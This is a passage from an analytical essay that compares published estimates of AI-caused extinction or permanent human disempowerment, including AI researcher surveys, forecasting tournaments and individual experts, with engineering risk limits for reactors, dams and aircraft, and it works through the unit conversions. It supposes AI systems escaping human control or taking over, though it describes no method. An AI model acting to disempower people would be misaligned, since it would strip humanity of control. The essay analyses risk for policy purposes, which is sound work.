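The conditional estimate is usually the better one to compare with a risk limit. A regulator licensing a reactor assesses how dangerous it will be when it runs, and does not lower that estimate because the reactor might never be finished. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence likewise needs to know the risk of building it. The unconditional estimate suits other decisions, such as how much a government should spend on preparing for the danger.

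Estimates also depend on which safeguards people assume. The MIT experts assumed that nobody would add any, but most people who give estimates do not say what they assume. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are not evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

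Researchers who write safety plans for short timelines, in which very capable AI arrives within a few years, sometimes deal with this by giving a separate chance of takeover for each level of political will. An example with invented numbers shows how such estimates work:

| Political will | Chance of this situation | Chance of takeover if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
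| Governments agree to slow down | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The leading company gives up its lead to work on safety | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Companies race and make little effort | 60% | 50% | 30% |

This researcher's overall estimate is 37%, but someone could honestly quote 10%, 20%, 37% or 50% from the same table, since each figure measures a different risk. The 10% is the risk that would remain under the best plan, while the 37% is the risk the researcher thinks humanity actually faces. Critics who object to the risk the researcher would accept should quote the figure for the plan the researcher recommends, while critics of the companies have more reason to quote the bottom row.

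### Individuals who give numbers, and those who refuse

Some insiders give higher estimates than Hubinger. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high. Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented.

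Low estimates are harder to find in the press, because many sceptics attack the estimates without offering their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that somebody could prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, objected to one proposed route to extinction, the creation of a deadly virus. He compared making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing.

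A list of estimates therefore tends to leave out people like Khlaaf and Xing. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make an estimate. An average of the percentage answers would leave out this third group. Counting their answers as zero would be equally wrong, because people who decline to estimate a risk aren't saying it is small.

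### The AI Impacts surveys

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking many people the same question, rather than relying on those who volunteer an opinion. The best-known series, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveys people who have published AI research. Katja Grace, who leads the series, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent repeated reminders. The response rate was 15%, with 2,778 people taking part. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%.

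Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they specified a time period. Only two appeared in 2022.

| Cause and period in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
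| "future AI advances" | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% median is hard to reconcile with the 5% median. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways together. In both years, the respondents who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

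Respondents whose question included the 100-year limit gave a mean estimate only about two percentage points lower than those whose question had no limit. They may have expected almost all the risk to come within a century, or they may not have thought much about the period. In the second case, dividing their answers by 100 would give a yearly risk that looks more precise than it is.

For another question, every respondent had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise the risk, so the mean was probably lower because respondents had to leave room for the good outcomes when dividing the 100%.

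The surveys also provide little information about extinction alone. AI Impacts deliberately included outcomes that amount to the end of humanity without killing everyone, and it acknowledges that nobody can tell how much probability respondents gave to each. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, which suggests that the share for literal extinction may be low. A headline that reports the result as a 5% or 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates the probability respondents gave to extinction by an unknown amount.

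### The survey published in September 2026

The researchers collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. They wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After they removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the general question about "future AI advances", the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave a chance of at least 25%.

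Estimates had risen only slightly since 2023, although the median had doubled from 5% to 10%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump between those two values. About 47% of respondents to the three questions had already given 10% or more in 2023, and the median moved once that share passed one half. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Hanania reports that half the answers in 2024 lay between 1% and 25%, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. With such a spread, the choice between median and mean matters. A few very high answers pull the mean up, so someone who distrusts them will prefer the median. But someone who thinks any of the respondents might be right, and cannot tell which, should use the mean. If two equally credible experts give estimates of 1% and 49%, the sensible estimate is 25%.

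Answers in the same survey varied with how the question was framed, which is a reason for caution about all of these figures. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

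### Objections and replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and thought they should have been asked to do so instead of being asked how much to worry.

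Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this should crowd out other topics. In her later FAQ, she adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and that the survey showed this was false.

Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which contain no assumption about what people will build. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely concedes it, describing the forecasts as rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated work. Her reply supports using the survey as evidence that many researchers are worried, but gives much less support for using 10% as a measurement of the risk.

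Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how humanity would die out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk a priority. AI Impacts answers that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias deliberately.

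Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. In 2023, however, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is the most useful evidence against the suspicion, because these people had little reason to join a survey out of concern. Few people dropped out after seeing the questions, since 95% reached the end.

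Non-response is still a weakness. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance in the latest survey were about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't respond think. The sample could also be biased towards low estimates. According to Portfolio, the researchers think it contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. In 25 interviews with AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI abilities. A sample with more company staff might therefore have given a higher median.

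Someone can also consistently think that a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation this year. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern when they could answer in their own words.

### How the audience and the form of the question change the answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll whose respondents selected themselves by coming to an event on the subject at Harvard. They answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Self-selection was not the only difference between the polls. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, their question contained an extra phrase about AI developing "unimpeded",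 and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to check who answered any poll before quoting it.

The form of the question can matter even more. In one experiment, people with college degrees saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. This is a problem for comparing AI estimates with risk limits, because the comparison also lists very small risks. An expert who has just read that aircraft designers work to a risk limit of one in a billion might give a lower estimate for AI than one who has not.

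AI Impacts doubts that this affects its own results much. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject, and had probably come across other small risks in doing so, gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. As far as Grace knows, only one experiment has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the low answers are more accurate than the high ones. These replies are reasonable, but they do not show which form of question produces more accurate answers.

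Agreement between estimates can also be misleading if they share a source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. Their typical answer matched the survey's latest median, probably because their training data included published polls. A chatbot's 10% therefore does not independently confirm the survey. People read the same polls, so some of the human estimates near 10% may not be independent either.

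### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about politics, economics and similar subjects. It also included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. One of the questions was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give these medians:

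| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the intervals are wide, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. All the medians cover only extinction, so they should be lower than answers to the AI Impacts questions, which also include permanent disempowerment. The medians are also old, because the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the participants had seen the systems that worry people in 2026.

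Participants discussed the questions and read each other's arguments, but the groups did not converge, probably mainly because nothing could show either of them to be wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are answered within months or a few years, so poor forecasters soon find out, but nobody will score a forecast about extinction by 2100 for a very long time.

The groups probably also started from different assumptions, which can make two people's estimates differ by a factor of ten even when they agree on every fact about present AI. Someone who starts from how rarely predicted catastrophes happen will want strong evidence before giving an estimate far above zero, while someone who starts from how AI systems work and how hard they are to control will see several plausible routes to disaster and want strong evidence before ruling them out.

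How participants were selected may have widened the gap. People who already thought AI dangerous had more reason to become specialists in existential risk, and that group gave the highest median. The institute picked superforecasters for their record on other subjects, which is weak evidence that they can predict an unprecedented technology eight decades ahead. But subject experts have often forecast poorly, so there is no strong reason to trust either group over the other.

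### The institute's later results

The institute has since set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members still disagree about much nearer events. In 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at around 81% or more, and another quarter put it at around 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

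In late spring 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* report published in Greek by Insider.gr. A disaster at that threshold would kill more than 800 million people but leave most of humanity alive. A forecaster's answer must therefore be at least as high as their estimate for extinction by AI over the same period, and could be far higher. *Bloomberg* concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying.

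*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, also covers harm without any deaths. It reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When rapid progress was not assumed, the median expert expected little change. Neither forecast is an estimate of AI takeover, because people would still be in charge.

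The panel's 23% figure for a "rapid" scenario by 2030 is the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. The institute had reported it as the chance of that scenario. It restored the original wording after criticism, according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

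### The main estimates side by side

The choice of estimate depends on the risk limit it will be compared with. Limits on deaths should be compared with estimates of extinction, which rules out Amodei's figure and, strictly speaking, the AI Impacts surveys. The surveys come closer to measuring AI takeover, but they combine it with extinction. For either outcome, using one low and one high estimate is safer than using a single number. Hubinger's 10% estimate for extinction is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though it covers a much shorter period.

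None of the estimates below specifies future safeguards except the one from the MIT study.

| Who made the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | International Business Times |
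| Geoffrey Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | Extinction | None stated | None stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Apparently extinction | None stated | None stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated | SMARTmania |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated | None stated | SMARTmania |
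| Three Chalmers professors | 60–80% | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | None stated | Omni |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | None stated | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None stated | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 9% | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | The long run | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues |
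| AI experts, 2022 | Median 3% | Extinction | By 2100 | None stated | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 | None stated | Grace and colleagues |
| Experts in the MIT study | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards | NDTV |

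## Putting the limits and the estimates in the same units

Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Because his estimate includes both an outcome and a period, an analyst can convert it into the units of almost any risk limit. If the chance is exactly 10% and the world has 8.2 billion people, the risk is from about 50 times to about 86 billion times the limit, depending on which limit is used.

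### From ten years to one

Most of the limits are yearly, so the ten-year figure has to become a yearly one. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it r. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − r, and ten years with probability (1 − r)^10, which must equal 90%. For a total risk p over t years, this gives:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

With p = 0.1 and t = 10, r is 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% a year.

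Dividing a 10% risk over ten years by ten gives 1% a year, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the total risk rises. A 60% risk over ten years is 8.8% a year, not 6%, because a disaster can happen in the ninth year only if there was none in the first eight.

The formula assumes a constant risk, which is reasonable for an old dam but doubtful for AI. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and worried about later ones. If the whole 10% risk were concentrated in a single year, both that year's risk and its ratio to any yearly limit would be about ten times higher than the average suggests.

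### The 10% estimate against seven limits

A yearly risk of 1.05% is about 105 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The US Army Corps of Engineers' guidance on levees (USACE, 2019) uses the same figure for the people most at risk, so the ratio is the same. The American goal for prompt deaths near a reactor is 5 in 10 million a year, which gives a ratio of about 21,000.

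Compton's limit of three in a million applied to a whole undertaking, not to a year of it, so the comparable figure is the full 10% takeover estimate, which is about 33,000 times higher.

The aviation limit is set per flight-hour, so the AI risk has to be converted to an hourly rate. Ten years contain about 87,660 hours, which makes the AI risk about 1.2 in a million per hour, or 1,200 times the limit of one in a billion. This comparison is naive because the limit covers only one of an assumed hundred failure conditions. The British authority that derived it started from one severe accident per million flight-hours from all causes, and the AI risk is only 1.2 times that. If every severe accident killed everyone on board, a person facing Hubinger's risk would be about as safe as a passenger who spent the decade in a 1960s airliner. The AI risk is about 25 times the recent rate of one fatal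 jet accident per 21 million flight-hours.

To find the expected deaths, multiply 1.05% by 8.2 billion, which gives about 86 million a year. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam is 0.001 a year, so the ratio is about 86 billion. (The bureau adds up expected deaths over every way a dam could fail. A complete figure for AI would likewise include disasters that kill only some people, and would be higher.)

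The table also gives ratios for the superforecasters' much lower estimate, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100.

| Limit or goal | 10% over ten years | 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, accident with 50 or more deaths: 1 in 5,000 a year | 52 times | 0.24 times |
| HSE, individual risk: 1 in 10,000 a year | 105 times | 0.49 times |
| Aviation, one failure condition: 1 in a billion per hour | 1,200 times | 5.6 times |
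| Bureau of Reclamation, more than 1,000 deaths: 1 in a million a year | 10,500 times | 49 times |
| US nuclear goal, prompt death: 5 in 10 million a year | 21,000 times | 98 times |
| Compton: 3 in a million in total | 33,000 times | 1,300 times |
| Bureau of Reclamation, expected deaths: 0.001 a year | 86 billion times | 400 million times |

### Why the measure matters so much

The last row doesn't match the others because expected deaths grow with the number of people exposed, while individual risk does not. If all 8.2 billion people faced HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected deaths would be 820,000 a year. The bureau's guideline is 0.001 expected deaths a year, so the two limits differ by a factor of 820 million when applied to the whole world, regardless of any estimate of AI risk.

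HSE had no reason to notice this, because an individual limit also keeps the total harm low when only a few thousand people are exposed. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces the maximum allowed risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected deaths are 0.1 a year.

Kent gives an example of the same effect. The main bound on the risk of a disaster at the Brookhaven collider was 2 in 100 million, which is comparable to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Most people would ignore a risk that small, but with six billion people then alive, it came to 120 expected deaths.

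*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found probabilistic risk analysis. He thought they reflected two ways of valuing risk that often conflict. Someone wondering how likely AI is to kill them needs the individual risk, while expected deaths are more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses expected deaths in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he writes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. His figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only 820,000.

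Measuring risk in expected deaths depends on a value judgment. Kent argues explicitly that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. On that view, accepting Hubinger's risk for a decade is at least as bad as accepting the certain deaths of 820 million people.

### A low estimate can pass one test and fail another

The superforecasters gave their 0.38% estimate in 2022, so it covers about 78 years. That makes the yearly risk about 1 in 20,500, or half the British limit for a member of the public. But the expected deaths are about 400,000 a year, which is 400 million times the dam guideline. Whether the forecast falls within the limit therefore depends on whether the limit applies to each person's risk or to total expected deaths.

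The favourable result depends on spreading the risk evenly over the rest of the century. If the forecasters expected all of it to fall within one decade, the risk in those years would be nearly four times the British limit. The average risk may therefore be within the limit even when the risk in some years exceeds it, which is a good reason to ask forecasters when they expect the danger.

Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of 26 as total risks and about 215 as yearly risks. The two measures differ by a factor of 820 million, so choosing the limit probably deserves more effort than debating the estimate.

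Over ten years, HSE's individual limit would allow a chance of extinction of at most about 0.1%, and the dam guideline would allow at most about 1.2 in a trillion.

### Extending the dam lines to all of humanity

The sloping part of the American dam line allows a yearly probability of 0.001 divided by the number of deaths. For 8.2 billion deaths, this is about 1 in 8 trillion a year. The steeper Dutch line for chemical sites allows 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, a formula that matches the Dutch guide values. For the same 8.2 billion deaths, it gives about 1.5 in 10²³ a year. Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion falls between the two.

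Hubinger's estimate is 86 billion times the extended American limit, the same ratio as for expected deaths. It is about 7 × 10²⁰ times the extended Dutch limit.

A line drawn for thousands of deaths may well be meaningless at this scale. The American slope covers only two factors of ten in the number of deaths, and reaching the world's population takes almost seven more. Beyond 1,000 deaths the bureau drew a flat line, which gives a ratio of 10,500. Most of the 86 billion therefore comes from extending the slope past the point where the bureau chose to end it.

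The extended line seems useless as an engineering standard. A project exactly at the limit would end in disaster once in 8 trillion years on average, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old, so nobody could test whether a project met the limit. The risk of extinction by asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year, is already about 8,000 times the extended American limit.

The extended American line makes more sense as a statement about values. Suppose someone thinks that one project should impose at most 0.001 expected deaths a year, and that a death in an extinction matters at least as much as a death from a dam failure. They must then accept a limit on extinction risk of 1 in 8 trillion a year, however odd it looks, or give up one of the two premises. The 0.001 figure is easier to give up, since the bureau chose it for its own dams.

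The Dutch line is harder to defend in this way. Its extra steepness reflects how people react when a hundred die in one place instead of ten. That reaction doesn't show that the line should stay as steep through another eight tenfold increases in the number of deaths.

The 10% estimate exceeds every limit in the table, so this uncertainty affects only the size of the gap. It can also change whether the 0.38% estimate exceeds a given limit.

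### Counting future generations

The extended lines become stricter still if future lives count. Kent roughly assumes 10¹⁷ such lives, which would lower the American line to 1 in 10²⁰ a year and the Dutch line to 1 in 10³⁷. The individual risk stays at 105 times the British limit, because people who never exist are not exposed to it.

Kent suggests that readers can test whether they value future lives in this way by asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. If 99% of people died, 82 million would survive, so extinction would be about 1% worse counting only present deaths. Someone who thinks extinction would be enormously worse must be counting something else, most likely future lives. Kent thought too few people had debated the question for anyone to know which answer most would give.

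The same choice affects what counts as the disaster. A takeover that killed no one but kept the human population very small forever would prevent nearly as many future lives as extinction.

If the estimate of AI takeover risk is 10%, an argument for regulating AI does not need to count future people. The ratio is already 86 billion without them, and including them would make the argument more speculative without changing its conclusion.

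### Stuart Russell's multiples

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has made several of these comparisons in public, including one in a late 2025 interview with Whitworth, published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He reasoned that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

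Russell did not say which AI risk he had used. The interview includes estimates by company leaders of 10%, 20% and 25%. A 10% risk over ten years would be about 1 million to 10 million times his limits, so his multiple is ten times too low for Hubinger's estimate. His multiple is almost exactly right for a 10% risk spread over a century, which is 0.105% a year. Dividing 1% and 10% by the figure for a meltdown, instead of the figure for extinction, also gives his multiple.

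By February 2026 the multiple had grown. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell said engineers at leading companies now put the risk at 60% or 70%, and that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing 10% and 50% by one in 100 million gives that range. But if Russell calculated it this way, he divided a total risk by a yearly limit, which is probably the easiest mistake to make in such a comparison. If the engineers meant the next ten years, a 60% to 70% risk is about 9% to 11% a year, or 9 to 11 million times the limit. At 10% over ten years, the ratio is about 1 million.

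Russell's nuclear figure is also questionable. According to Mint, he said Europe requires its nuclear plants to keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. The table in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists that figure for France and Russia, but as the limit for a large release of radioactive material. For core damage, which is closer to what most people mean by a meltdown, it gives both countries 1 in 100,000, and the American benchmark is 1 in 10,000. Reactors have melted down about once in 4,000 reactor-years, which is 2,500 times the rate Russell called acceptable.

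If Russell had started from the American benchmark and tightened it by the same factors of 10 and 100, he would have reached a limit for extinction of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. Hubinger's estimate would then be only about 1,000 to 10,000 times the limit.

In another respect, Russell was lenient. Under the rule behind the American dam line, a limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown would suit a disaster 10 to 100 times as deadly, and extinction is far worse than that.

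A different argument supports his limit better. In testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes, he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about that often, though the yearly risk of extinction from such an impact is perhaps a tenth of that. This argument compares AI with another threat to everyone and does not depend on the nuclear figure.

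### A refinery's risk matrix

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a comparison by an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The engineer speaks only for themselves. The comparison uses a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Each step in probability is a factor of ten, and the probabilities are normally per year. Companies may tolerate a risk in the orange zone for a while as they work to reduce it, but one in the red zone can shut down a whole plant.

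The engineer estimates that the highest risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The worst credible outcome of AI is extinction, and the engineer takes its probability, 5% to 10%, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The grid has to be considerably larger to include this risk.

Those survey answers have no end date, while the matrix uses yearly rates. Spread over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is two rows lower on the matrix. This hardly affects the conclusion, because extinction is about ten columns beyond a single death. Even at that rate, the expected deaths are 4.2 million a year, or 42 billion times the refinery's limit for one source.

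The engineer concedes that the 5% to 10% is the total risk from a whole field, not the annual risk from one project. This matters more for individual risk. If five companies contributed equally to Hubinger's 10%, each would impose about 21 times the British limit instead of 105. The dam guideline also applies to one facility at a time. If all 360 of the bureau's dams and dikes just met it, their combined expected deaths would be 0.36 a year. Hubinger's estimate would be 240 million times that total, compared with 86 billion times the guideline for a single facility.

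The engineer makes a smaller mistake in using car crashes as a sanity check, noting that an average American's yearly risk of dying in one is also about 1 in 10,000. That is one person's risk from all car crashes, while the refinery figure is the chance that one piece of equipment kills somebody. If a refinery had 500 workers and 100 sources of danger, each at the accepted level, there would be 0.01 expected deaths a year, and each worker's risk would be 1 in 50,000. The engineer admits to ignoring such factors for simplicity.

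The engineer is right that Compton's figure of three in a million is about four orders of magnitude below 5%. The ratio is about 17,000. Neither figure is a yearly probability, so no conversion is needed.

The engineer then guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 0.005% and 0.05%, which is about 17 to 170 times Compton's limit. These figures support the engineer's doubt that anyone can meet that limit.

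### Zamalloa-Chion's table

*Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) has the widest collection of limits, in a table that covers cars, carcinogens and electronics as well as the French and Russian reactor figures. To make very small numbers readable, the table gives them as log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. For a small risk this is roughly the power of ten, so a 1 in 10,000 chance is about −4 and a 1 in a billion chance is about −9. Hubinger's 10% is about −1 as a total risk and −2 as a yearly risk.

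Log odds make the numbers easier to scan, but some are still per year and others per hour, per launch, per use or per lifetime. Comparing them directly can be badly misleading. For example, the strictest level of the standard for safety-related electronics allows a failure probability of −4 each time a rarely used system is needed, or a failure rate of −8 per hour for one in constant use. For a system needed once a year, both limits allow almost the same yearly risk because a year has nearly 10,000 hours, even though the second figure looks 10,000 times stricter.

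The entry for American bridges is better because it gives both periods. The target is −3.63 (about 1 in 4,300) over a bridge's lifetime and −5.51 (about 1 in 320,000) a year. Hubinger's yearly risk is about 3,400 times the yearly target. Comparing his ten-year total with that yearly target would give 32,000 instead.

Other entries are not limits on harm. One is the "five sigma" rule that physicists use to decide whether to announce a discovery. It limits the chance that random noise alone would produce such a strong signal, and a mistake usually leads to an embarrassing retraction. Another is the yearly 1 in 16 chance of collapse that engineers found at the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper. Everyone agreed that this was too high, which shows only that the acceptable risk was lower. The 1 in 16 figure is also about six times Hubinger's yearly risk.

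The table clearly supports Zamalloa-Chion's complaint that people tolerate too high a chance of extinction if we use Hubinger's estimate, but the case is much weaker with the superforecasters' estimate. Hubinger's yearly risk is about 350 times the target for the structural failure of an ordinary house and about 80 times that for a storage shed. The superforecasters' yearly risk of 1 in 20,500 falls between the targets for a shed, about 1 in 8,000, and a house, about 1 in 33,000. Showing that a shed's level of reliability is too low for the human species requires taking the number of deaths into account, which most of the table leaves out.

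### Limits that look alike

Some errors come from copying a limit without its unit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) states that American nuclear plants must keep the risk of deaths from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and explains in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks that people already face. A reader who missed the footnote might take the figure for a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times looser than the real goal for prompt deaths. Hubinger's estimate would then appear to exceed the limit by a factor of 10 instead of 21,000.

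Two papers on AI risk management, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), set the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour beside the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Both state the units correctly, but the aviation limit still looks 100,000 times stricter. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, has a yearly chance of disaster of about 3 in 10,000, three times the British figure. The limits also cover different events, since the aviation limit is for the loss of an aircraft and the British limit is for the death of a member of the public.

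Some AI estimates do not cover a fixed period, so converting them to yearly risks requires a further assumption. A table of expert views in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes a philosopher's estimates of extinction risks over the next 100 years, such as 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. It also includes the 5% chance that AI researchers gave for an extremely bad "long-run effect" of advanced AI, which has no end date.

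A table in the trade magazine NS Energy appears to give one risk limit in the wrong unit. It lists tolerable losses of life from several organisations, all in "lives per year". That unit is correct for the Canadian Dam Association's limit of 0.001 for a dam failure, but HSE's figure of 0.0001 for large industrial plants appears to be its limit on one person's yearly chance of dying. If a reader took HSE's figure as a limit on expected deaths across the whole population, Hubinger's estimate would be 860 billion times the limit instead of 105 times.

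## Checking whether the probabilities are of the same kind

An AI estimate and a risk limit can have the same units and still be different kinds of number. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft is a requirement, and a manufacturer has to show that its design meets it. Evan Hubinger's 10% is one person's forecast about systems that nobody has built. Some critics therefore think the two should not be compared at all.

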